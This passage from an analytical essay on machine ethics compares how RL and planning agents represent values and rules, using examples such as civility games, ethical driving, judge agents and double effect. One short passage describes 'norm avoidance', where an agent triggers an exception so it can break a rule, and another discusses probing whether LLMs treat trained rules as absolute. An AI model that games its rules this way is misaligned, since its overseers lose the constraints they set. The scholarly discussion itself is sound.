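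A more basic weakness of the comparison is that a reward doesn't have to measure how good anything is. The penalty for entering the patient's room is for the action itself, so it applies even if the patient stays asleep. A designer can therefore put a prohibition into the reward as a penalty, or turn a value into a constraint. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, suggests giving each virtue its own reward and accepting only policies that reach a minimum on each. To find the good and the right in a particular agent, one has to look at what its rewards and constraints are about.

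### Norms and praise in one reward

In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) include claims about both the right and the good in each moral value. They argue that duties alone leave out acts that are good but not obligatory, such as charity. They define a moral value as a pair ⟨*N*, *E*⟩, where *N* is a set of norms that prohibit, permit or oblige actions, and *E* is a function that grades actions from −1 (very blameworthy) to 1 (very praiseworthy).

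In an example game about civility, an agent on its way to work finds garbage blocking its path. It can throw the garbage aside, which is quick but hurts another agent if one is standing there, or take it to a bin, which is slower. The value of civility prohibits hitting the other agent and gives using the bin a grade of 1.

The ethical reward for an action is the sum of two parts:

- *R<sub>N</sub>* is −1 for each norm that the action violates.
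- *R<sub>E</sub>* is the action's grade if the grade is positive, and 0 otherwise.

The agent therefore receives no penalty for an action that is blameworthy but permitted. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose this to avoid restricting the agent further, but as a result the negative grades never affect what the agent learns. A designer who wants the agent to avoid something bad has to include a norm against it.

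The agent also has a task reward *R*<sub>0</sub>, which is 20 at its destination and −1 everywhere else. It maximises *R*<sub>0</sub> + *w*(*R<sub>N</sub>* + *R<sub>E</sub>*), where the weight *w* determines how much ethics counts. Three policies can be optimal, depending on *w*:

| Policy | Task | Norms | Praise | Optimal when *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −0.5 | 0 | below 5.2 |
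| Regimented | 1.43 | 0 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The upper threshold is *w* = 7, above which 0.59 + 0.24*w* exceeds 1.43 + 0.12*w*. With *w* set to 7.1, a standard learning algorithm converged on the ethical policy, which always uses the bin, in fewer than 1,500 runs of the game.

The labels fit fairly well here. The norms are deontic and the grades are evaluative, and the regimented policy shows that following the norm does not guarantee high grades, since it never breaks the norm but earns only half the available praise. This is still not Hurka's distinction, because the grades apply to actions, and nothing in the design represents a clean street as good or an injury as bad. If the theory of the right is whatever produces the final verdict, as it is for Cointe and colleagues, then here it consists of the weight and the maximisation, and the norms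 are just one of the inputs.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want ethics to take absolute priority, so that the agent pursues its task only within the ethical policies. They prove that some finite weight *w* on the ethical reward always achieves this, provided that at least one policy breaks no norm and also receives as much praise as any policy can. This condition excludes exactly the cases that divide consequentialists from deontologists. In Thomson's surgeon case, suppose that a norm prohibits killing and that each life-saving transplant has a grade of 1. Killing the healthy person subtracts 1 from the ethical reward and the five transplants add 5, for a total of 4 before any discount for delay, while doing nothing yields 0. An agent with this ethical reward would kill, and raising *w* would only strengthen its preference for killing, because the prohibition is now a penalty that enough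 praise can outweigh.

A later version by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (2026), handles several values in an order of priority. Its self-driving car has the values of safety, comfort and achievement (the car's own task), and its behaviour changes with the order. Knoks and Slavkovik prefer this to a single moral reward because the car can have several kinds of moral reason. But they object that the order is the same in every situation, although a promise might matter more than someone's welfare in one case and less in another. They also object that achievement is a matter of self-interest, so an agent that ranks it above a moral value such as comfort will sometimes put its own task ahead of that value.

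### A moral principle as a constraint

In 2021 Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, took the opposite approach and kept ethics out of the reward altogether. They argue that small changes to a reward can have large and unpredictable effects, and that combining a task and an ethical theory in one number forces the designer to convert one into the other. Their planning agent has three parts:

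1. The *decision-making model* describes the task and contains the reward. Its designers call it amoral.
2. The *ethical context* contains the information needed to apply an ethical theory.
3. The *moral principle* takes a whole policy and returns "moral" or "immoral".

The agent looks for the policy with the highest reward among those its moral principle permits. Because the principle judges whole policies, the agent can avoid a step that is harmless in itself but leads to trouble later, whereas a program that checks one action at a time would allow that step.

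Svegliato and colleagues give three pairs of context and principle. For divine command theory, the context is a list of forbidden states, and a policy is moral if it has no chance of entering one. For Ross's prima facie duties, the context lists duties, a penalty for neglecting each one, and a tolerance, and a policy is moral if its expected total penalty stays within the tolerance. For virtue ethics, the context is a set of action sequences performed by moral exemplars, and a policy is moral if every action it takes matches one an exemplar took in the same state.

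They tested these on a simulated car that has to cross a city quickly. The table gives what they call the *price of morality*, the value lost by following the constraint, as a percentage of the value of the unconstrained policy:

| Constraint | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid speeding | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Forbid speeding, and normal speed among many pedestrians | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
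| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Imitate cautious drivers | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Imitate cautious and "proactive" drivers | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The proactive drivers avoid highways and places with many students, which nearly doubles the cost of the second trip. By the formal definition, adding exemplars should never raise the cost, since the car has to match only one of them at each step, but the program evidently required it to be cautious and proactive at once. The second and sixth rows are identical because the cautious drivers avoid exactly what the divine commands forbid, apart from some needlessly slow driving that a car meant to arrive quickly wouldn't do anyway.

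Svegliato and colleagues separate ethics from the task. Their context and principle correspond poorly to a theory of the good and a theory of the right. The context can be a list of forbidden states or a list of duties, both of which are deontic. It also has to change with the principle, because each principle requires its own kind of information. A designer who switched from divine commands to virtue ethics would have to replace the forbidden states with exemplars. By contrast, Berreby and colleagues can apply several principles to a single theory of the good.

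The version of Ross's theory is also doubtful. For Ross, a duty gives way only to a weightier duty. Here the tolerance lets the car breach a duty, up to a limit, just to arrive sooner. With a tolerance of 9, the car drives at normal speed among heavy pedestrian traffic on the first road, although no other duty requires it to hurry.

A utilitarian principle would need a real theory of the good, since the context would have to contain a measure of well-being and specify whose well-being counts. Svegliato and colleagues left utilitarianism for future work. A follow-up by Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, added the notion of a moral community and ethical frameworks that depend on it.

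Svegliato and colleagues also compared constraints with rewards in a small user study. Seven experts in planning and robotics each had to make the car obey some moral requirements, once by changing its reward and once by filling in the context for prima facie duties. Under these requirements, the car could speed in light pedestrian traffic, or drive at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once per trip on average, and could never speed in heavy traffic. Every policy the experts produced with the duties met the requirements and was as fast as the requirements allowed. Most of the policies they produced by changing the reward were either too aggressive or needlessly slow. The experts took 24 minutes on average with the duties and 45 with the reward.

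Seven people is a small sample, and the test favoured the duties. "At most once on average" is a limit on an expected total, which is what the tolerance expresses. The best way to use the whole allowance can be to speed with some probability, as the car with a tolerance of 9 does. A reward can't single out such a policy, because in problems of this kind some policy without randomness always earns at least as much. So the experts may have had trouble with the reward partly because no reward would have worked. This difficulty doesn't arise in the civility game, where being ethical means having the highest possible ethical score, which a large enough weight always achieves.

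### Judges that supply the reward

*A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (Chaput, Duval and colleagues, 2021) divides the work between judging agents and learning agents. The judging agents contain explicit moral rules written in logic. They evaluate what the learning agents do and reward them accordingly. According to *Machine Ethics and Normative Systems*, a presentation of the approach, the reason for this is that designers often don't know which action is correct but can judge an action.

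The approach is based directly on the model of Cointe and colleagues. In *Judgment of Ethics of Behavior*, Duval proposed that a learner should use the moral judgment of an agent from the ETHICAA project as feedback. If "moral" has the meaning Cointe and colleagues gave it in 2016, the judging agent uses only its theory of the good, not its ethical principles or their ranking.

*Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) describes the simulated smart grid in which the learners trade energy. At each step an agent chooses six quantities, such as how much energy to consume and how much to buy. It can draw on a local hydropower plant, buy dirtier energy from the national grid, share with other agents, or sell for profit. The ethical considerations include each agent's comfort, equal comfort among agents, and avoiding overconsumption. Chaput and colleagues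 found that the learners adapted their behaviour to the judges' rules, even when the rules changed during the experiment.

In AJAR, a later framework of this kind, each judge has one moral value and a network of arguments for and against the claim that an action respects that value. Some arguments defeat others in a given situation. The judge works out which arguments survive and converts them into a number, often by comparing how many are on each side. The framework then combines this number with the reward for the agent's main task (Alcaraz, 2026, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*).

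The judges' rules correspond to the theory of the good in the sense of Cointe and colleagues, with the same reservation that rules about actions look more like prima facie duties. The formula that combines the judges' numbers and the instruction to maximise the result take the place of an explicit theory of the right. The conversion to numbers also discards information, because the learner does not receive the reasons behind a judge's verdict. If a judge counts arguments, "this leaves a neighbour without heating" has the same weight as "this uses slightly more than last week".

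### Reasons without a theory of the good

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) object to ethical rewards in general. They argue that using such rewards assumes that the moral quality of an action is a quantity, and leaves the agent without a justification for what it does. Their own agent learns its task from a reward, but its moral part contains no values, grades or penalties.

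It has rules of the form "if *X* is the case, that is a reason to do *Y*", and an order of priority among them, based on a logic by the philosopher John Horty. In their example, the agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, and the agent pushes anyone off the bridge who is standing in its way. It has two rules:

- **Wait:** if someone is on the bridge, wait.
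- **Rescue:** if someone is drowning, rescue them.

At each step the agent does the following:

1. It finds the rules that apply to the current situation.
2. It checks whether any next move is compatible with all of them. If someone on the bridge is blocking the way to a person who is drowning, no move is.
3. If the rules conflict, it follows the one with higher priority. If neither has priority, it chooses at random.
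4. It rules out every move that is incompatible with the remaining obligations, and chooses among the rest according to its ordinary policy.

The agent starts with no rules and learns them from a judge, who can be a person or a program. Suppose the agent waits while someone drowns. The judge tells it that it should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. The agent adds this as a rule if it doesn't already have it, and ranks it above the rules it was following.

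All of this belongs to the theory of the right. The agent can give the reason for a rescue, which the other learners cannot do, but it cannot explain why someone's drowning is a reason to help. Knoks and Slavkovik treat these as separate explanations, and the second has to come from a substantive moral theory, for example about bad consequences or respect for dignity. They see this separation as an advantage because people who disagree about the theory can still agree that someone's drowning is a reason to help.

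The missing theory of the good makes a practical difference. To reach the drowning person, the agent has to push the other person off the bridge, so it prevents one drowning by creating the risk of another. Because it gives priority to rescue, it does this without comparing the two outcomes, and it would do the same if there were five people on the bridge. A designer could add a rule about groups, but would have to foresee the need for it.

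A fixed order also can't represent a judge who changes priorities for good reasons. If the person in the water is a strong swimmer and the one on the bridge is a small child, the judge may reasonably tell the agent to wait. The agent would then rank each rule above the other, which the logic doesn't allow. Baum and colleagues mention inconsistent feedback as an open problem, but this feedback is inconsistent only because the rules describe the situation coarsely. They worked through the example by hand and left experiments for later.

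### What remains after training

The bridge agent checks its rules at every step, so they remain separate from its reward for as long as it runs. The civility agent's learning algorithm instead stores one number for each action in each state, an estimate of the total future reward. Hitting someone loses the agent 7.1 points, using the bin earns 7.1, and the points for the task go into the same estimate. Once the agent has learned, nothing in it marks hitting as forbidden rather than just low in reward. The norm isn't necessary in this game, because an agent that always uses the bin never throws garbage at anyone, and a large enough reward for using the bin would produce the same policy.

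Designers can delay this loss by keeping the rewards separate during training. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a method that finds every policy that would be optimal under some way of combining the rewards, so that someone can choose between them afterwards. The chosen policy is still only a list of what to do in each state. The ethical car's policy is also such a list, but the car's context and principle remain separate parts of the planner, and an engineer can use them to check the policy or calculate a new one. The judges in the smart grid also remain after training, but the learner would have no rules to consult if someone switched them off.

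The division can also disappear before training starts. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an agent by Noothigattu and colleagues that plays Pac-Man and is supposed to avoid eating ghosts. The researchers inferred a reward from examples of the desired behaviour. This reward penalises eating ghosts, but it also gives points for eating dots, the ordinary aim of the game. The examples showed good behaviour and good play together, so the inferred reward mixed the two. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that there is no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral.

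Even an explicit rule can fail if the agent has some control over whether it applies. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*. If a ban on speeding has an exception for emergencies, for instance, an agent that gains from speeding has an incentive to cause an emergency so that it can speed without breaking the rule. The rule and its exception give the agent no reason to avoid causing the emergency, but an agent with a theory of the good could at least count the emergency as bad.

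Developers of language models face the same issue when they train a model on written principles. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) describes two common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's judgements of a model's answers become a single reward. In constitutional AI, critiques that an AI produces from a list of principles replace that feedback. Because a single reward handles conflicting values badly, some researchers now use a separate reward for each value and adjust the weight of each reward when they deploy the model.

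Separate rewards of this kind divide values from one another, but not from rules. Honesty and kindness might each have a reward, and the model would still treat both as things to have more of. A written principle can forbid something absolutely, but if training turns every judgement into a score, the rule reaches the model in the same form as a preference, perhaps with a larger number. The model may still learn to treat the rule as absolute, since it can learn patterns that no single score expresses. One test is to make breaking the rule more and more worthwhile, as the hospital robot's short cuts do. If the model eventually breaks the rule, the rule was only a penalty. Otherwise, it may be a constraint, or the penalty may be larger than anything the test offered.

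## What keeping the two apart makes possible

When training turns values and rules into a single score, nobody can change one and leave the other as it was. Designers who keep the theory of the good and the theory of the right as separate parts expect five benefits, and each depends on an assumption:

1. A designer can replace either part and leave the other alone. This assumes that each part works with any version of the other.
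2. Two agents that reach different verdicts can find out whether they disagree about values or about principles. This assumes that they mean the same things by the same words.
3. An agent can explain a decision in two steps: what was good or bad about the action, and why that made it right or wrong. This assumes that people understand such an explanation better than one that runs the two together.
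4. People who are not programmers can set the values. This assumes that they can do so without knowing how the rest of the program works.
5. An agent can judge another agent by borrowing one of its theories. This assumes that it has access to that theory and can combine it with the rest of its own ethics.

Some of these benefits might come just from writing an ethical theory down explicitly, whether or not anyone divides it in two.

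### Replacing one part

Berreby and colleagues argue that a designer can study the effects of one model by replacing it while keeping the others constant. In their medical program, for example, they change the doctor's account of the Good from helpfulness to the right to life by replacing four statements with three others, and all eight principles run unchanged.

Keeping the theory of the good separate from the theory of the right saves work. A designer who writes two accounts of the good and eight principles can combine these ten items into 16 complete theories, rather than writing out all 16 in full.

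The 16 combinations are less varied than they sound, though. Each one labels the treatments Alpha, Beta and Gamma permissible or impermissible, and together they produce only seven different patterns:

| Permissible treatments | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| All three | 5 |
| None | 4 |
| Alpha only | 3 |
| Beta only | 1 |
| Gamma only | 1 |
| Alpha and Beta | 1 |
| Beta and Gamma | 1 |

Six of the seven patterns appear when the doctor values helpfulness. Valuing the right to life instead adds only the seventh, "Alpha and Beta", and changes the verdicts of only three of the eight principles.

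A designer can edit either part without editing the other, but the effect of the edit depends on both. To predict how a new theory of the good will change an agent's decisions, the designer has to know which principle of the right the agent applies. Berreby and colleagues call their models "interdependent".

The count of seven is mostly a fact about the medical case. Three treatments allow only 2³ = 8 patterns, so the 16 combinations could never have produced more than eight. A case with more options could tell more of them apart, up to a maximum of 14. (The code of conduct and Kant's formula don't use the model of the Good, so changing it never gives either of them a new pattern.)

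The figure of three principles out of eight also depends on the scenario. Suppose we add a fourth drug that cures nobody, kills five patients and leaves 95 unchanged. If the Good is helpfulness, the drug has only bad effects, so the principle that bans purely bad effects forbids it. If the Good is the right to life, the program counts the 95 unchanged patients as a good effect, and the same principle permits the drug. Changing the Good now affects four principles instead of three. A single scenario can therefore prove that two combinations differ, but not that they are equivalent, because they may give different results in another scenario.

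### Finding the source of a disagreement

Suppose that one doctor combines helpfulness with act utilitarianism and another combines the right to life with double effect. The published verdicts also cover the two mixed combinations, so we can see what happens if the doctors exchange one part of their ethics. The table lists the treatments that each combination permits:

| | Act utilitarianism | Double effect |
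|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Gamma | Beta |
| Right to life | Alpha | Alpha and Beta |

The two doctors disagree about every treatment, but not for the same reason each time. Their disagreement about Alpha comes from their values, because both principles permit Alpha under the right to life and forbid it under helpfulness. Their disagreement about Beta comes from their principles, because double effect permits Beta and act utilitarianism forbids it, whatever the Good is. Gamma is permissible only if the doctor has both helpfulness and act utilitarianism, so their disagreement about Gamma cannot be attributed to either their values or their principles alone.

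I think this is the best argument for the division, because it gives exact answers for Alpha and Beta and shows why Gamma has no exact answer.

Agents can also disagree about facts. In Cointe and colleagues' Robin Hood program, Little John gives something to Peter, and Robin judges this unethical because he believes that only Paul is poor. Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. When the program gives Robin those beliefs without changing his ethics, he judges the gift ethical. This comparison requires the program to store beliefs separately from ethics, but not to store the good separately from the right.

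The comparison of values is less reliable because it depends on the agents' shared ontology. The ontology gives them the same names for values and, as Cointe and colleagues add in the French version, the same scale for rating actions. But it doesn't specify what the names mean, which can depend on an agent's social and cultural background.

Suppose two agents both have the rule that being respectful is good, but only one has a value support that counts frank criticism as respectful. Comparing their theories of the good would show a difference. If the second agent considers frank criticism good anyway, because it is honest, then they differ only about the word "respectful". If it considers frank criticism bad, they disagree about how to treat people. To tell these cases apart, the agents have to compare the actions they rate as moral, not just the values they name. Even this requires a common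 list of actions and a common understanding of "moral".

People seem to differ in this way, or at least some designers have planned for it. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) describes a system that learns through dialogue what each participant means by "respectful" behaviour in a simulation where agents farm apples.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It separates what a value means, which it calls the *grounding*, from how important the value is to someone. It grants that agents may disagree about what values mean, but argues that their value systems can be meaningfully compared only if they agree on a grounding. Its model therefore gives a whole society one grounding and lets groups differ only in how important each value is to them.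 This rules out disagreements that Cointe and colleagues wanted to allow, such as whether a particular gift is generous.

Principles pose a different problem because the ontology doesn't contain names for them. Cointe and colleagues suggest comparing the actions that two agents' theories of the right select. If the selections match even though the agents have different values, the two theories agree in that context, though they may differ in others. In the medical case, rule utilitarianism and the ban on purely bad effects give identical verdicts in both published runs. Under helpfulness, they would differ on the fourth drug, which the ban forbids but rule utilitarianism permits if the drug falls under the same rule as the other "uncertain cures", whose total is still positive.

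The division also lets an agent judge another using a theory other than its own. In an example from Cointe and colleagues, a layperson judges a doctor by the medical code, although that code doesn't bind laypeople. An agent would do this by replacing its own moral rules with the doctor's and keeping its own principles. It would also need a list of the doctor's possible actions, since moral rules can mention specific actions. The doctor's rules are easy to get because medical codes are public, but an agent that doesn't know another's rules has to use its own.

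### Explaining a decision in two steps

Robin's choice shows how a two-step explanation would work. Giving to Paul is moral because it is generous and Paul is poor. It is the right thing for Robin to do because no possible action is both moral and desired, and his next principle favours a moral action he doesn't desire.

Naming a value is often not enough to explain a decision. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people the advice of three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas. In one, the user must choose between going to a close friend's birthday party and staying at home to prepare for a work presentation. One reply recommends the party because being there shows care for the friend. Another appeals to the same value to recommend staying at home, because caring for her also means keeping up the friendship without overextending oneself.

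This seems to show that an explanation needs a second step, though the step missing here isn't an ethical principle. The two replies differ over which action promotes care for a friend. In the 2016 model, that would be a difference between value supports, which are part of the theory of the good.

The participants responded to reasons separately from decisions. When choosing whom to ask for advice, 40% of the time they picked the chatbot that appealed to the value they ranked higher but recommended the option that this value was supposed to count against. They picked the one that matched both their value and the expected decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only the decision 29% of the time. The preference disappeared when they chose an adviser for new tasks without seeing what it would recommend. When the chatbot would only be consulted, 12% wanted none at all, compared with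 38% when it would act for them. Park and colleagues measured which advisers people chose, but not how well people understood them.

Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, did test understanding. Their system has the relevant division. One part gives every action and fact a number, which is negative if it is morally bad, and a separate part contains three principles that use the numbers:

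- Deontology forbids plans that contain an inherently bad action.
- Utilitarianism permits only plans that lead to the best state the agent can reach.
- The do-no-harm principle forbids plans that cause something bad.

The researchers recruited 300 people and analysed 245 of them, after excluding those who finished too quickly or too slowly. Each participant read a robot's judgement of the trolley problem, with an explanation based on one of the three principles, then predicted what the same robot would conclude about pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley. Participants who had read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing than the other participants did. The deontological and utilitarian robots had both approved of pulling the lever, so participants must have used the robot's reasons as well as its verdict.

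This is decent evidence that a short explanation can convey a principle, although Krarup and colleagues note that they tested few principles and only one dilemma. It is weaker evidence for explaining in two steps. The deontological explanation was that pulling a lever "is not inherently bad". To predict the next verdict, participants also had to know whether the robot regarded pushing a man off a bridge as inherently bad, and they had no information about this. Presumably they assumed that the robot's valuations resembled their own. If its valuations had been stranger, they would have guessed wrong, and an explanation that stated the valuation separately might have helped.

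As of late 2026, no user study appears to have compared two-step explanations with explanations that combine the steps. A good test would change only a robot's values, or only its principles, and ask people to predict the new verdicts.

### Setting the values without programming

The claim that separate representations make an agent easier to configure has become more cautious over time. In 2016 Cointe and colleagues wrote that they make configuration easier for non-specialists. The French version a year later says that they *could* make it easier. Bonnet's 2023 slides list a specification that is "easy" (his quotation marks) for non-experts to read as a merit of explicitly stated ethics, but he offers no test with users. A design can apparently be readable without a theory of the right, since Bonnet also describes value-based argumentation, in which each argument promotes a value, as understandable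 to non-experts, while listing its lack of ethical principles as a drawback.

Setting values in these programs seems harder than it sounds. To make helpfulness a value in the medical program, a user has to name it and then specify which events display it or its opposite, using the program's own labels for those events. A user who forgot to mark killing as the opposite of helpfulness would create a doctor that treats 30 deaths as neutral. Menus could hide the labels, but they could offer only events that a programmer had already included.

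Choosing a principle can be simpler. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) describes how HERA, a software library for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", packages principles as ready-made classes. A programmer loads a principle and a causal model of the situation, and the library checks whether the situation satisfies the principle. But as *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) points out, a person has to build these models, and the agent can't revise them when its circumstances change. Separating the good from the right doesn't reduce this work, which may well be the hardest part of the configuration.

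The closest evidence is about explicit rules in general. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a tool for writing normative requirements and finding faults in them. In four case studies, the tool helped four stakeholders from different disciplines understand and resolve faults in the rules. Svegliato and colleagues found that their seven experts did better with explicit duties than with a reward, but those experts worked in planning and robotics. Neither study compared a divided theory with an undivided one. There seems to be no published study in which people who can't program configure an agent with separate theories of the good and the right.

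Explicit rules may not be the best way for ordinary users to express their values. Participants in the apple-farming study didn't have to write any, because the system learned their definitions of respect from conversation.

### Explicit theories without the division

Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, designed a format called Genet that stores each ethical theory whole. They used it to represent utilitarianism, egoism, Kantianism and Christian divine command theory. A Genet file records whom the agent acts for, who counts morally, whether the theory judges consequences or the actions themselves, and a list of principles. Each principle labels something, such as killing, as good or bad and specifies whether it applies to the agent, to others or to both.

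One of Rautenbach and Keet's test cases concerns Mia, an alcoholic who has a robot carer because of an injury. She is very drunk and asks the robot for another drink. Rautenbach and Keet work out the arguments by hand, since Genet stores theories but doesn't reason with them. If the robot follows utilitarianism, or egoism on Mia's behalf, it should refuse because the drink would harm her. If it follows Kantianism, it should bring the drink, on the debatable ground that refusing would treat her as a means to the robot's goal of healing her. Divine command theory permits either, because the Ten Commandments don't mention drunkenness.

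A designer can replace one whole theory with another and get a different verdict, and the robot can cite the principle behind that verdict. An agent could also judge someone by loading that person's entire theory. None of this requires separating the good from the right, and neither does the order of preference that Rautenbach and Keet suggest adding for cases where principles conflict. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, puts HERA and the framework of Berreby and colleagues in the same category because both are modular and can combine different types of ethical theory.

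The division matters when someone wants to change part of a theory. Genet's files for utilitarianism and egoism list the same five goods, which come from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs. The main difference is that the utilitarian promotes everyone's needs and the egoist promotes only the agent's. A user who doesn't think that love belongs on the list has to delete it from both files, whereas a program with a separate theory of the good would need only one deletion. The exchange between the two doctors would also be laborious in Genet, because somebody would have to write each mixed theory as a new file. (Genet's setting for consequences or actions looks like a small theory of the right, but the basic theory fixes it and users can't change it.)

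Rautenbach and Keet would see a risk as well as a benefit in easy replacement. They warn that a slight alteration to a theory can drastically change its verdicts, and they recommend making it hard for users to switch. Genet also limits what users can edit. They can remove needs from utilitarianism but not add any, add commandments to divine command theory but not remove any, and make no changes to Kantianism's principles. These limits are meant to stop a theory from turning into a different one or becoming incoherent. The framework of Berreby and colleagues has no comparable safeguard. A user could pair act utilitarianism with politeness as the only value, and the program would permit all three treatments, because none of their effects counts as polite or rude.

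## What the theory of the right needs to be told

A designer can replace an agent's theory of the good without changing its principles only if the new theory still supplies the information those principles use. In the 2016 design, the goodness process supplies a set of moral actions, so the only information it provides about each action is whether it is in the set. This is enough for a principle such as "do what is possible, desired and moral", but not for many others.

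The case of the murderer at the door shows the problem. According to Cointe and colleagues, telling the truth satisfies one of B's moral rules and a desire, while lying and refusing to answer each satisfy only a moral rule. All three actions are possible. Lying and refusing therefore belong to exactly the same sets, since both are possible and moral and neither is desired. A principle that depends only on which sets an action belongs to has to treat them alike. In the published table, however, refusing passes and lying fails, both under the principle against breaking any moral rule and under the doctrine of double effect. (Each action in the model also has a description of its conditions and consequences, which a principle could look up. But nothing in that description marks a consequence as good or bad.)

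The definitions leave it unclear what information a principle can use. A principle is defined as taking the moral rules and values as inputs, but *EE*, which applies the principles, receives only sets of actions. Cointe and colleagues kept this mismatch in the French version. Even the definition of a principle, the broader of the two, includes the values but not the value supports. A principle could therefore use the rule that generosity is good, but not the statement that giving to Paul is generous.

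The programs are somewhere in between. Robin Hood's principles check two labels, one for moral actions and one for actions that are explicitly not moral. In the stock market program, each label also includes the name of the value it comes from, but the printed principle does not use the name, so an "immoral" label counts the same whichever value produced it.

A designer has to choose how much information the theory of the good passes to the theory of the right. If it passes little, such as a bare set, anyone can rewrite the moral rules and every principle will still run, but some principles are impossible to compute. If it passes the rules themselves, a principle can use them, but its verdicts may then depend on how the rules are written. Suppose an agent's principle is to break as few moral rules as possible, and it must either hit someone or both lie and break a promise. With the rules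 "hurting people is immoral" and "breaking faith with people is immoral", each option breaks one rule. If the designer splits the second rule into one about lying and one about promises, the rules still condemn exactly the same acts, but the second option now breaks two rules, so the agent hits someone.

### What double effect requires

The doctrine of double effect is a demanding test of the connection. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) classes it as a hybrid, because it combines consequentialist and deontological tests. The table compares what each condition requires with what the 2016 model can supply:

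| Condition | Information required | From the set of moral actions | From the rules, desires and descriptions of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act itself is good or indifferent | a valuation of the act apart from its effects | unreliable | yes, if a rule names the act |
| The agent intends only the good effect, and there is no other way to get it | the agent's aims and alternatives | no | desires and a list of actions, but not aims |
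| The bad effect is not a means to the good one | which effects are bad, and which lead to which | no | no |
| There is a proportionate reason | the size of each effect | no | no, since a rule can grade an action but not an effect |

The set is an unreliable guide to the act itself because an action needs to satisfy only one rule to be included. A lie that prevents a murder is in the set, even if another rule condemns lying. A neutral act, such as pulling a lever, may be left out because no rule mentions levers.

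An agent's desires can't be substituted for its aims. In an example from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Louis wants to kill his uncle and has a plan to do it, but then runs over a pedestrian who happens to be the uncle. Louis wanted the death and caused it, but did not intend it when he hit the pedestrian. A program that identified aims by looking for consequences the agent desires would wrongly count the death as intended.

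The theory of the good also has to distinguish effects that are bad in themselves from effects that are bad only because of their connection with something else. Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, states the classic doctrine in terms of the first kind, which he calls "basic" evils. Closing a road is bad only because it delays people, but a designer might mark the closure itself as bad. If workers then need the road closed to repair a bridge, the program will classify the closure as a bad effect used as a means and forbid the repair.

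Judging whether an act is proportionate can require more information than the sizes of its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes Aquinas as saying that a man who defends himself with a good intention still acts unlawfully if he uses more violence than necessary. To apply this rule, a program needs information about whether less violence would have worked, and comparing the attacker's injuries with the defender's life doesn't provide it.

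Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, give their program most of these inputs explicitly. It uses a classification of acts as forbidden or not, a utility for each effect, the agent's intentions, and a test for means. They ran it on the switching and pushing versions of the trolley problem, with two people in danger and a third who would die in their place. The program permits switching and forbids pushing, and the cases differ only on the test for means. (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord add a condition that the agent would rather not have to act at all, but leave it out of the formal version because it needs difficult counterfactual reasoning.)

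The 2017 framework by Berreby and colleagues gives the theory of the right much more than a set, since its principles can use the weights of good and bad events and the causal links between them. But its check on the act itself can miss bad acts, because it forbids an action only if the model of the Good labels it as bad. The medical program has no label for giving a treatment, so every treatment passes by default, as would any act whose badness the designer forgot to enter.

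Someone also has to decide which events count as an action's effects. Berreby and colleagues (2018) distinguish causing an event from enabling another agent's choice. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, Pat causes the harm and John enables it. Likewise, B would enable a murder by telling C where A is. If only caused events count, A's death is not an effect of B telling the truth, and double effect gives little reason to object. If enabled events also count, A's death has to be weighed against whatever B gains. Which events to count is partly an ethical question, but the answer would be in a part of the program that is supposed to be free of ethics.

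### Means and intentions in code

Berreby and colleagues treat using an event as a means as equivalent to intending it, so their double-effect rules do not check intention separately. Ordinary statements of the doctrine also switch between the two ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, contrasts harm as a means with harm as a side effect, then summarises the doctrine as a contrast between what someone brings about intentionally and what they merely foresee. But the equivalence fails in the program in two ways.

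People can intend harm as an end. Suppose a doctor gives patients Beta in order to kill a rival who is among them. The treatment passes the test for means because the rival's death leads to nothing good, and Beta's total is still positive, so the program permits the treatment. The definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* would not permit it, because that definition rules out intending a bad effect as either a means or an end.

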